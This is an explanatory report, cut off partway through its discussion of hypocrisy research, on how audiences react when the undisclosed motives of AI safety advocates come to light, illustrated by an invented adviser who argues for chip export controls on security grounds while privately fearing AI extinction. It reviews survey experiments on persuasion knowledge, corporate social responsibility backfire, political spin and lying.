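# What it costs AI safety advocates when their undisclosed motives come to light

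## What is an undisclosed motive, and what could its exposure cost?

An undisclosed motive is a reason that an advocate has for supporting a policy but does not tell the audience. Most people who argue for a policy have more than one reason for it, and they tend to give the reason they expect their listeners to share. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the stated reason can differ widely from the main one. For example, some people who cite national security worry most that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Psychologists and political scientists have studied what happens when listeners discover such a difference, but the speakers in their studies were mostly sellers, companies and presidents.

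In an invented case, an adviser urges Congress to limit the sale of advanced chips to China because the Chinese military could use them. She believes this argument, but she never mentions her main reason. She fears that faster AI development could end in human extinction, and she expects that the companies building AI would race each other less if China had fewer chips. A journalist then obtains an essay in which she explained this reason to friends, and reports it.

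Her fear is a form of extinction concern, the belief that advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently end human control. Many people in the field share it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in July 2023 agreed with the statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog post that defends the concern, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a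 similarly permanent loss of human power.

In public, the adviser makes a security argument, meaning a case for an AI policy based on national security. Her argument is the standard one. The United States has tried for years to limit China's access to chips from Nvidia, the leading maker, because it does not want the Chinese military to benefit from them (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, The Korea Times, 2026).

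The policy is an export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that grants the licences, began in January 2026 to judge sales of certain advanced chips to China and Macau case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, lists conditions for sellers. A seller may not export more than half as much computing power under the licence as it has shipped to American customers in the same chip, and it must affirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use. The second condition formally applies the adviser's public argument. In November the government added limits on remote access to such chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration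 Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three more chip bills to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

Effective altruism, a term that comes up constantly in these disputes, is a loosely defined movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a person's money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists its main causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and AI falls under the last of these. Its donors are a major source of funding for AI safety work. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, so nobody has the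 authority to say what its members must believe. The adviser might belong to the movement, be funded by its donors, or have come to her fear without ever hearing of it.

### Three distinctions

A pretext is a stated reason that plays no part in why the speaker supports the policy. The adviser's security argument is not a pretext, because it is one of her two sincere reasons. The other is her fear of extinction, which influences her more.

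American judges have drawn a similar line. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. But the Secretary had started work on the question about a week after he took office, with no hint that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director, who did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find the best rationale", and tried two other offices before the Justice Department's civil rights division agreed to ask for the data. When the Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways to meet the division's need, the Justice Department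 declined, which was odd for an agency that wanted data. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

The Court did so even though it had found the Secretary's choice reasonable on the evidence before him. There can be a reasonable case for a policy, then, even when the official making that case is insincere. The Court tolerates unstated reasons partly because it holds that judges should not pry into the workings of another branch of government. Senators and newspaper readers are under no such restraint when they judge the adviser, so the Court's tolerance does not carry over as easily to politics in general.

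Suppose she became convinced tomorrow that AI could never threaten humanity. If she would still want the limits, perhaps narrower ones, then security is one of her real reasons. If she would lose all interest in chips, and had picked the military argument because it appeals to people in Washington, then it was a pretext, even if everything she said about the Chinese military was true. The case is more awkward if she thinks the military danger justifies the loss to American chipmakers only when combined with the danger of extinction. Her stated reason still adds weight, so it is not a pretext by the definition above. But she would have offered the senators an argument that does not persuade her by itself, and they might well feel cheated.

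How much blame the adviser attracts may also depend on what she did to keep her fear private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. An adviser who gives only the security argument has said nothing she believes to be false, so she has not lied. But if a senator asks whether fears about runaway AI have anything to do with her position and she answers "no", her denial is a lie.

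Some answers fall between silence and denial. She might tell the senator, "I have studied the Chinese military for ten years", which is true but invites him to infer a "no" she hasn't said. Philosophers call this a palter. Silence can also amount to a statement when everyone understands it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1987 Californian perjury case about a prospective juror who failed to raise his hand in response to questions. If the committee's chair asked all witnesses to declare any other reason for their views, and the adviser kept quiet, she would be close to the juror's position. Some writers go further and count withholding information with the intent to deceive as lying, even when no statement is made. On their view, whether the adviser lied in the plain case depends on her intent. She lied if she meant the senators to think that security was her only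 concern, but not if she left out her fear because the hearing was about something else. These disputes are about the meaning of "lying" and don't settle how wrong each kind of conduct is. The distinctions matter here because an audience may forgive an omission but not a denial, so an experiment on one doesn't establish how people would react to the other.

The remaining distinction is between exposure and accusation. A motive is exposed when the audience learns of it from evidence, as when the journalist produces the adviser's own essay. An accusation is someone else's claim that she has a hidden motive, whether or not it is true. If a chip company's lobbyist had said on television that everyone who favours the limits secretly expects an AI apocalypse, that would have been an accusation, even though it was true of her. It would also have accused her colleague, who has thought about little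 but missiles for twenty years and has no hidden motive.

Accusations of a hidden motive are easy to make, and they need not agree with each other. Astral Codex Ten lists motives that critics have attributed to AI companies whose leaders warn of extinction: making the product sound powerful, drawing attention away from nearer harms, or bringing in rules that would shut out competitors. The post replies that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Those earlier warnings are strong evidence that they didn't invent the fear for commercial ends, because they had less to gain at the time. They could still have acquired a commercial motive later, while keeping the old belief. Similarly, if the adviser had been writing about the Chinese military since before she first worried about AI, she could answer a charge of mere pretext in the same way.

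### Four costs

The journalist's report could harm the adviser and her cause in four ways, which later evidence measures separately.

1. Trust in the speaker. A month after the report she tells a senator's staff that smugglers are moving chips through a third country, and they no longer take her word for it.
2. Belief in the argument. The senator begins to doubt that the Chinese military would use the chips at all.
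3. Support for the policy. He votes against the limits.
4. The reception of later advocates. A year on, somebody from another organisation asks to see him about safety tests for AI systems, and his office does not reply. Loss of trust in people or causes other than the one exposed is called spillover.

Each of these can happen without the others. The senator may decide that the adviser is slippery but still think the chips are dangerous. Or he may still believe what she said about the military but turn against the limits. Her fear of extinction would apply equally to American companies, so he now suspects that she will be back next year to ask for limits on them.

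The public argument over chip sales to China shows that a claim can be right or wrong whatever the motives of the person making it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a clear financial interest in selling to China, and he argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that members of the Trump administration back this argument, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds that the sales themselves would boost the Chinese industry. Who is right depends on factories, prices and engineers in China, and knowing both men's motives wouldn't settle it. Huang's interest is public, and listeners can still weigh his argument, but they may be less patient with an interest they have had to discover.

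Support for the policy is the hardest of the four to trace in real life, because so many other things affect it. Suppose the adviser's essay had come out in the same week as a spying scandal that led lawmakers from both parties to call for tighter chip limits. Support for the limits would probably have risen, and nobody could have said how much higher it would have gone without her essay.

### What a survey experiment can measure

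Researchers avoid this difficulty with survey experiments, in which respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a text and then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Kreps and Roblin (2019), in *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity*, say the method is popular mainly because it avoids selection effects, which often spoil other data. In the adviser's case, for example, the people who would seek out the journalist's report may be those who already disliked her.

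A good experiment on her case would need three versions. Group A reads her security argument and nothing more. Group B reads the same argument and then the journalist's report. Group C reads testimony in which she gives both of her reasons from the start. If A, B and C also stand for the share of each group that supports the limits, then

B − A = (C − A) + (B − C).

The left side is the total effect of exposure, compared with a secret that never comes out. C − A is the effect of holding the view openly, and B − C is what hiding it adds. Without group C, we can't tell whether respondents dislike what the adviser fears or that she hid it from them. The right advice depends on which it is, because openness would fix only the second problem.

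Suppose support is 60% in group A, 52% in group B and 55% in group C. Exposure then lowers support by 8 points, 5 because of the view itself and 3 because of the concealment. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on any of these differences is a little over 4 points, so the 8-point drop is clear, but the 3 points for concealment could be chance. The researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. A study that finds no penalty for concealment may therefore have been too small to detect one.

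Random assignment also does not make the survey resemble Washington. Respondents are shown the report, whereas most voters would never see it, so in that respect an experiment is likely to overstate the damage. It may also understate the damage, because respondents read the report once, while the adviser's opponents could repeat it for years. Respondents usually learn of the motive as a settled fact, with no reply from the adviser, so the result concerns exposure and may not hold for a contested accusation. They are also mostly ordinary citizens, not the people who decide whether to invite her back.

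These limits affect some of the four costs more than others. A researcher can ask directly about trust in the adviser and belief in her argument, provided the questions distinguish the two. A survey can also ask about support for the policy, but respondents risk nothing by answering, so their answers may not show how a senator would vote. The reception of later advocates is the hardest to measure. An experimenter can introduce a second adviser on the next page and ask whether respondents trust him less, but that measures spillover after only a few minutes. It can't reproduce what happens when a congressional staff member remembers the story a year later and mentions it to another.

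## How do people react when they suspect a hidden motive?

Listeners often wonder about a speaker's motives long before anyone finds proof. A senator might notice that the adviser knows a surprising amount about AI research for someone who talks only about missiles. If he then suspects a hidden motive, his reaction may depend as much on his own state of mind as on anything she has done. Most research on such suspicion comes from marketing.

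### The persuasion knowledge model

The usual starting point is Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), a theory of how people cope with attempts to persuade them. In the model, an agent tries to persuade a target, and both have goals of their own. The target draws on knowledge of the topic, the agent and persuasion itself. In the adviser's case, the senator's topic knowledge is what he knows about chips and the Chinese army. His agent knowledge is what he knows about her, including her career, her employer and whether she has been right before. His persuasion knowledge is what he believes about how and why people in her position try to win over people in his.

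*Vigilant Against Manipulation* (Kirmani and Zhu, 2007) says that a consumer's persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how those tactics affect attention and emotion, which are effective or appropriate in a given situation, and what the firm's goals are. A senator would have similar beliefs about lobbyists, think tanks and constituents with a grievance.

Suppose the adviser opens her testimony with a photograph of a Chinese military drone. At first the senator takes it as information about drones. Then it occurs to him that she chose it because committees respond to pictures of weapons. Friestad and Wright call this moment a change of meaning. He now treats the photograph as a tactic, and he draws conclusions from it about her as well as about drones. He might discount what she says or ask her a hard question. But recognising the tactic doesn't have to make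 him hostile, and he might decide that showing a photograph is a fair way to make a point and carry on listening.

A suspected motive can also change how people interpret what they have already heard. If the journalist's report appears months after the hearing, the senator may think back over the testimony, and passages he took for her reasons may now seem like persuasion techniques. He could stop finding an argument convincing after accepting it for a long time, even though nobody has said anything new about the Chinese military.

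### Who becomes suspicious, and when

*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) reports experiments in which people's use of their persuasion knowledge depended on how easily an ulterior motive came to mind and how much attention they had to spare. The experiments compared targets, who were mentally busy talking with a salesperson, with observers, who only watched. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a reader's summary, the salesperson flattered the customer either before a purchase, when a wish to make the sale was the obvious explanation, or afterwards, when it was not. When the motive was obvious, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, targets were less likely than observers to do so, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere.

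Campbell and Kirmani explain this by dividing the judgement into two stages. People first form an impression automatically ("she seems nice") and then correct it for other possible explanations of the behaviour ("but she wants her commission"). The correction takes effort, so a busy person may never make it. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found the same dependence on attention when people are asked whether they intend to do something. Such a question can change what people later do, and most people don't see it as an attempt to influence them. Consumers who recognised the attempt adjusted their behaviour only if they had enough mental capacity left to do so.

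A senator in a hearing is much like the busy customer. He has to follow the testimony, watch the clock and think of his next question, so he will probably take the adviser as sincere unless a hidden motive is already easy to think of. A journalist watching the hearing has more attention to spare for the adviser's motives, and so do the senator's staff when they read the transcript the next day. A briefing can therefore go well with the person who receives it and look worse to others who watch it or read about it later.

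Legislators do have far more practice than shoppers. Every day they meet people who want something from them, so suspecting an ulterior motive probably takes them little effort. But they are used to looking for financial motives. A senator who checked whether the adviser worked for a rival chipmaker would find nothing and might trust her more. Fear of extinction is an unusual reason for wanting an export control, and he is unlikely to think of it until somebody suggests it.

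Something outside the conversation can suggest a hidden motive. Xing's notes report that when Campbell and Kirmani brought persuasion motives to mind beforehand, in a way unrelated to the sale, busy targets became more likely to use their persuasion knowledge. Reminders of tactics in general did not have this effect. If the same holds in politics, a newspaper article claiming that people who favour chip limits secretly fear runaway AI would make a busy senator more suspicious than a general warning about slick witnesses would, whether or not the claim was true of the witness in front of him.

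Observers have more attention to spare, but that doesn't make their suspicions correct. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, a University of British Columbia thesis, Main found that customers who were flattered before a purchase allowed about the right amount for ulterior motives, while those flattered afterward reacted more negatively than was warranted. Customers can evidently be suspicious even when the sale is over, which qualifies Campbell and Kirmani's result. Envy may account for part of the difference between targets and observers. In research summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), the investigators argued that watching someone else receive a compliment invites an unwelcome comparison, which makes the observer dislike the flatterer. They also argued that this dislike persists as a gut feeling even after the observer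 decides the compliment was sincere. A rival expert who never gets invited to brief senators might be suspicious of the adviser for a similar reason.

People can also react differently to the same ambiguous sign depending on what they have been thinking about. Kirmani and Zhu asked 129 students to write down either their hopes and aspirations or their duties and obligations, then showed them an advertisement for a camera called Calan. Every version cited a study in which consumers rated Calan's pictures as better than a competitor's. In the least suspect version, the magazine *Consumer Reports* had done the study and the advertisement named the competitors. The ambiguous version also cited a *Consumer Reports* study but compared Calan only with "the leading brand". In the most suspect version, the company had done the study itself and the rival was again unnamed.

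| Version of the advertisement | Students who listed hopes | Students who listed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Independent study, named rivals | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Independent study, unnamed rival | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Company's own study, unnamed rival | 2.89 | 3.21 |

The figures are average attitudes to the brand on a scale from 1 to 7. The students agreed about the clear cases, but those who had been thinking about their duties treated the ambiguous advertisement as if it were the suspect one. They also rated the camera's quality lower, at 3.72 compared with 4.51. When Kirmani and Zhu planted a suspicion of manipulation in a further experiment, students who had been thinking about their hopes reacted the same way as those who had been thinking about their duties. National security officials think about duties and threats at work every day, so the audience the adviser most wants to reach may be quick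 to see manipulation in an odd detail, such as an unexplained interest in AI laboratories. This is a guess based on an experiment about cameras, but it could be tested.

### Good works that backfire

People normally explain behaviour by the person's character, so they assume that someone who does a kind thing is kind. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and Steven Fein and his colleagues showed in 1990 that suspicion weakens it. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) summarises the work, explaining that suspicious people consider several plausible motives at once and hold off from drawing the obvious conclusion about character. This kind of suspicion is closer to suspended judgement than to condemnation, since Fein's participants were willing to credit an actor with good qualities once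 they learned something that made it unlikely that he had acted only from an ulterior motive.

Yoon and colleagues ran three experiments to find out when suspicion turns into condemnation, using companies with bad reputations that support good causes. In the first, 128 students read about an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Some read only a description of the company, while others also read that it gave money either to fight cancer, which its products cause, or to protect the environment. They learned of the donation from either the company's advertisement or an independent organisation that rates corporate conduct. The second experiment repeated the design with 124 students and Exxon, which the text described as the worst polluter in its industry. This time the environment was the cause related to the company's harm, cancer was the unrelated cause, and the independent source was a newspaper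 article.

| What the students read | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about good works | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, company's advertisement | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, company's advertisement | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Students rated a cigarette company on a scale from 1 to 7. When the company advertised its donations to cancer charities, its average rating was almost a full point lower than when students knew of no donations. When someone else reported that it had donated to an environmental charity, its average rating was higher by about the same amount. The researchers could not distinguish the effects of the other two combinations, an advertised environmental donation and a cancer donation reported by someone else, from chance.

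In both experiments, the students rated the likelihood that the company wanted to improve its image at about 6.5 out of 7 on average, whatever the cause and the source. They took this motive for granted, and it did no harm by itself, but their belief that the company also cared about the cause varied. If listeners treated the adviser the same way, they could accept that she had another reason for wanting chip limits, provided they still believed that she sincerely cared about security. The damage would come if they concluded that security was only a pretext.

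In the third experiment, Yoon and colleagues gave 139 students evidence about the company's priorities. The cigarette maker advertised its support for cancer charities as before. Some students read that it had given the charities $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million advertising the fact, while others read the same figures reversed. The company scored 4.17 when it gave more than it spent on advertising, 1.63 when it gave less, and 3.27 when students knew nothing of its giving. A maker of nicotine patches, which began with a good reputation, rose from 5.65 to 6.30 when it gave more than it spent on publicity and fell to 4.21 when it gave less. Its reputation therefore didn't protect it, although its lowest score was about the same as the cigarette maker's highest.

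The spending figures are the part of these experiments that most resembles exposure, because readers can infer from them what the company really cares about. Advocates leave similar evidence of their motives. Suppose the journalist found that the adviser's organisation spends nine-tenths of its budget on research into runaway AI and a tenth on the Chinese military. Readers might judge the adviser as the students judged the boastful company, even though her security argument was sincere. She would be in a stronger position if she had spent years on military questions unrelated to AI, or had backed security measures that do nothing to slow AI down.

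It is unclear how large these effects would be outside a classroom, because each experimental group had only about 25 students and Yoon and colleagues say they deliberately used strong versions of every condition. Their explanation of the results is less certain than the results. The students' ratings of sincerity statistically accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the effects of cause and source in the first two experiments. But the students rated the company before they rated its sincerity, so some may have called it insincere because they already disliked it.

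The students found the information about the donations equally believable in every condition, rating it close to 5 out of 7. They thought less of the company but didn't doubt that it had given the money. Kirmani and Zhu's students, by contrast, thought less of the camera itself when they became suspicious. In the suspect version they had little besides the company's word to go on, and in the ambiguous one the company had left out the name of the rival. Suspicion may therefore do more harm to claims that a listener can't check independently. For example, a senator can look up Chinese military procurement, but he has to trust the adviser's account of a confidential conversation with a chip smuggler.

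### The motive or its concealment?

None of the companies in those experiments admitted that it wanted a better image, so the results can't show whether admitting it would have helped. *When Is Honesty the Best Policy* (Forehand and Grier, 2003) tested this directly with 160 students at a university on the American West Coast. As Coppock (2003) describes the study in *Coming Clean*, the students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, athletic clothing and health insurance, each of which had started a programme for the public good. The software company, for example, encouraged its employees to teach people to use computers and paid them for the hours they volunteered. In one version it said only that it hoped to help with a major social problem, and in another it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software. The experiment also varied how obvious it was that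 the company stood to gain. The students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company on seven-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

Companies got their lowest ratings when they claimed to be acting purely for the public but obviously stood to benefit. Acknowledging an obvious benefit didn't seem to hurt them. The effect was strongest among students who had thought about the company's reasons before rating it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception*, Grier said that consumers become sceptical because they perceive deception, not because a company combines charity with business.

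By contrast, students who had not thought of the profit motive themselves rated companies that disclosed it lower than companies that kept quiet, although MIT Sloan Management Review describes the difference as marginal. People don't usually feel deceived about a connection they haven't noticed. Coppock concludes that candour matters more when customers are more sceptical.

Forehand and Grier's results suggest that people mind concealment more than the motive itself. Their students can be compared with the three groups proposed earlier for an experiment on the adviser, in which group A hears only her security argument, group B also reads the journalist's report, and group C hears both of her reasons from the start. The unsuspecting students who read only about the public good resemble group A. Those who read the candid version resemble group C, and they liked the company a little less, so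 the motive itself slightly lowered their opinion. The students who could see the benefit for themselves, and then read a statement that left it out, are closest to group B. They gave the lowest ratings of all, while students who saw the same benefit and read a candid statement did not hold it against the company.

The experiment is an imperfect match for the adviser's case, because nobody in it caught a company hiding anything. The students in group B's position inferred the motive from what they could see, such as the obvious link between computer lessons and software sales. Chip limits have no such obvious link to a fear of extinction, so most of the adviser's listeners would start out unsuspecting, and with unsuspecting listeners, saying nothing looks slightly better than candour. They would become suspicious once the journalist published, or once the accusation was familiar enough for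 them to think of it unprompted, and her earlier silence would then count against her. Whether she could repair the damage by speaking up at that point is a separate question about timing.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers, with 57 separate data sets, on how audiences react when they learn that a company has paid for a piece of content, as when a blogger labels a review as an advertisement. Disclosure lowered people's attitudes to the brand, their opinion of the source and the credibility of the content. It also made them more likely to recognise the content as advertising, to draw on what they knew about persuasion and to resist the message. This larger body of evidence seems at first to contradict the case for candour.

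The conflict largely disappears once we look at what the studies compare. A study of labelled and unlabelled content compares readers who know about the payment with readers who may never suspect it. In the terms used for the adviser, it measures the difference between C and A. Eisend and colleagues therefore give good evidence that openness hurts the communicator when the audience would otherwise have noticed nothing, which agrees with what Forehand and Grier found among their unsuspecting students. This comparison doesn't measure what happens to a blogger whose readers learn about the payment from someone else. An advocate who reads the meta-analysis as an argument for silence is assuming that she will never be found out.

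### When recognising a tactic helps the speaker

For many years researchers tended to treat persuasion knowledge and scepticism as the same thing. Isaac and Grayson (2017) challenged this in *Beyond Skepticism*, with four studies in which people who thought about a persuasive tactic sometimes trusted the speaker more. Isaac and Grayson first asked more than 400 consumers to judge 20 sales and advertising tactics, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017). The consumers regarded several tactics as helpful and honest, with promises to match a competitor's price and to refund unsatisfied customers near the top. Offers "for a limited time only" and comparisons between a product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel, came near the bottom.

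Isaac and Grayson then showed people an advertisement for headphones. They asked one group to consider why a company might advertise this way and the other to think about what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted favourable reviews by industry experts, the people who had thought about the tactic liked it more than the other group did. When it used paid actors to praise the product, thinking about the tactic did not make people like it more. Grayson suggests that consumers trust a tactic such as price matching because they can easily check whether the shop keeps its promise.

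This fits the original model, in which the target recognises a tactic and then decides whether it is appropriate. In *Priming Skepticism* (2020), Isaac and Grayson compared two ways of prompting people to think about persuasion. One drew attention only to the bad motives that may lie behind a message, while the other also mentioned good ones. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, the choice of prompt could change how sceptical people became, so some of the suspicion in older studies may have come from the experimenters' prompts. Yoon and colleagues similarly concede that the questions on suspicion in their Exxon study were "somewhat leading".

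News coverage can be one-sided in the same way. A report that calls the adviser's testimony a "cover story" directs readers to the worst explanation of it. If the report also mentions that she has studied the Chinese military for ten years, readers have a better explanation available. Whether they accept it may depend on whether they think her tactic is fair. People in politics routinely choose arguments to suit their audience, and many people would do the same when asking their boss for a day off. But the consumers in Isaac and Grayson's study rated sales tactics, so we can't infer from their ratings whether voters would consider this tactic closer to price matching or to paid actors.

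### A speaker with nothing to sell

After thirty years, research on persuasion knowledge still focuses mainly on marketing. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as what consumers know about common marketing tactics and what they assume marketers hope to achieve. The adviser isn't a marketer, and her case differs from commercial ones in ways that could make exposure either more or less damaging.

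Companies in these studies profess a noble motive and leave out a selfish one, whereas the adviser gives a conventional reason and leaves out her fear for everyone's survival, including the senator's. A customer who discovers the salesman's commission learns that the salesman gains at his expense. A senator who discovers the adviser's fear has less reason to think her greedy, but he may well think her strange, or suspect that she wants restrictions he would never agree to. He may also resent her for assuming that he couldn't handle the real argument, an insult shoppers rarely face.

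Shoppers also expect a company to be self-interested from the start, which is why the cigarette maker's wish for a better image surprised no one. Listeners don't expect this of an independent expert. If they trusted the adviser because they thought she had nothing to gain, the journalist's report makes her lose trust that the cigarette maker never had. She is in a similar position to the nicotine patch company, whose rating fell by almost a point and a half despite its good name.

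The backfire from related causes probably applies least to the adviser. It arose because the companies claimed to fight a harm they were causing, and the adviser isn't building AI. It would apply much better to an AI company that advertises its spending on AI safety. The adviser has more to fear from what Forehand and Grier found, because people can feel deceived even if the speaker made no money. It is harder to learn from these studies how strongly people feel this towards a speaker who meant well, because hardly anyone in them thought the companies meant well.

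## Do people punish leaders and advocates whose stated reasons were not their real ones?

Political leaders often give the public one reason for a policy when they have several, and scholars have studied this most closely in war. According to The Journal of Politics Blog's *How U.S. Presidents Try to Shape Public Opinion*, American presidents describe their reasons for using force accurately when those reasons are popular, but play down, spin or leave out the main reason when it would be unpopular. The adviser did much the same with the senators.

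### Presidents who mislead the public about war

In *Limited Spin*, Maxey (2021) ran three survey experiments on how people respond when they learn that a president has misled them about military action. She separates deceit, or outright lies, from spin, which is stressing some facts over others so that fewer people object. Suppose a president bombs a militia mainly to keep a shipping route open. It would be deceit to say that the militia has chemical weapons when he knows it has none. If he talks only about massacres the militia really committed, that is spin, and the adviser's testimony is far closer to this than to deceit.

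Political scientists had disagreed about whether either one hurts a president. Some expected the public to defer to him on national security, where he knows much more than they do. Others expected his lies to come out and the backlash to outweigh what he had gained. Both camps argued from historical cases, which can show whether leaders feared a backlash, but Maxey objected that they reveal little about how the public responds.

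Her first experiment tested whether people punish a misleading president, and whether they treat spin and lies alike. People did punish him, even for spin, by lowering their support for his policies, at least in the short term. So a president could not have escaped punishment by pointing out that everything he said was true, and the adviser shouldn't count on that defence either. The result is also evidence about the third of the four costs of exposure, lost support for the policy, which the adviser would presumably mind most.

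The adviser hid a fact about herself, whereas a president who talks only about massacres hides facts about the war that citizens need to decide whether to back it. Her account of the Chinese military left nothing out, but her hidden reason does affect what she wants the policy to be. If the limits are meant to weaken the Chinese army, Congress could lift them after a lasting peace, but she would want to keep them to slow AI down. A senator who voted for them as a temporary military measure could fairly complain that she had meant to win his support for a different policy.

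In her second experiment, Maxey looked at the nature of the threat, the president's apparent intent and how the operation ended. A successful operation reduced the penalty but did not remove it. The adviser would therefore still be penalised, but probably less if the limits had visibly set back Chinese weapons programmes before the journalist found her essay.

Participants punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for deliberate misinformation. Perhaps they didn't believe the mistakes were honest. In that case, senators may not believe the adviser either when she says she left out her fear only because the hearing was about China. Or perhaps participants resented being misinformed about the war, whether or not it was deliberate. That would be better for her, because what she said about the Chinese military was accurate.

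The third experiment added party loyalty as a factor. According to Maxey, Republican leaders who worry mainly about their own base had the most freedom to mislead. The adviser has no party base; her closest equivalent is the listeners who wanted chip limits before they met her. They may well forgive her, but she didn't need to persuade them.

APSA's *The Face of the Problem* describes separate experiments on political lies, in which approval of how Donald Trump had handled a situation fell by nearly nine points when he was the public face of the lie, and by less when a subordinate was. An invented Pennsylvania mayor whose administration had lied about whether it could pay for school lunches also lost approval when he was the public face of the lie. These results are only a rough guide to the adviser's case, because they concern lies rather than undisclosed motives, and because most Americans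 had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiments. Since the adviser testified in person, she would be the public face of whatever her organisation had left unsaid, and people might judge her more harshly than the director who approved her testimony.

### Who punishes, and who shrugs

An average penalty can hide people who don't mind the lie at all. Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023) looked for such people in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?* They reasoned that voters judge a president's lies by the standards they apply in their own lives, so those who find everyday lying acceptable should be more lenient. Their survey experiment focused on Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate and deceive) and self-monitoring (the habit of presenting oneself strategically to suit different audiences).

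Most people were willing to punish a president who lied about the use of force. People who scored high on either trait were far less willing, and in some cases did not punish him at all. Suppose exposure lowers support for the adviser by 12 points among two-thirds of her audience and has no effect on the rest. The average loss in a survey would be 8 points, which doesn't match the loss in either group. She would need to know which group the senators belong to.

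There is some reason to think politicians belong to the lenient group. Their job requires them to adjust how they speak to each audience, as high self-monitors do, so they may see the adviser's choice of argument as ordinary competence. The earlier experiment with the camera advertisement suggested that people in security jobs might be quick to notice a hidden motive, but an official can notice one without holding it against anyone. Voters may be less forgiving, though, and a senator who privately thinks the adviser did nothing wrong could stop inviting her to avoid explaining her to a local newspaper.

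Yarhi-Milo and Ribar also used causal mediation analysis to check whether views about the morality of lying explained the difference. Roughly, this method estimates how much of the link between a trait and a reaction passes through a third factor, here the belief that lying is acceptable. Their analysis supported the theory. But nobody can assign people a personality at random, so the estimate is reliable only if nothing else produces both the belief and the leniency. General cynicism about politicians might, since a cynic has little reason to be outraged when a president turns out to have lied.

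People also differ in what they mean by honesty. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a conception based on sincerity from one based on accuracy. The adviser was honest in the sense of accuracy, because her claims about the Chinese military were true, but she was less sincere, because she kept quiet about what worried her most. If a colleague had blurted out at the same hearing that AI was going to kill everyone, and got half his figures wrong, listeners who value sincerity might have thought he was the honest one.

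### Why people dislike hypocrites

Critics often call people with undisclosed motives hypocrites. The word usually refers to someone whose conduct contradicts a standard or value they profess. People judge hypocrites harshly, though it isn't obvious why. A student who cheats in an exam and condemns cheating has done the same wrong as one who cheats and says nothing, and has at least spoken up for a good rule. People may dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, for showing weak will, or for knowing their conduct is wrong and doing it anyway.

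Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people object to hypocrites because their condemnation of others sends a false signal about their own behaviour. When someone condemns cheating, listeners infer that he doesn't cheat and think better of him, so a hypocrite gains a good opinion he hasn't earned.

Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested the idea. In the first, 619 people read about characters in everyday situations, including an athlete who might have taken performance-enhancing drugs and a student who might have cheated on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the bad behaviour, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning the behaviour improved a character's reputation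 more than saying outright "I don't do that".

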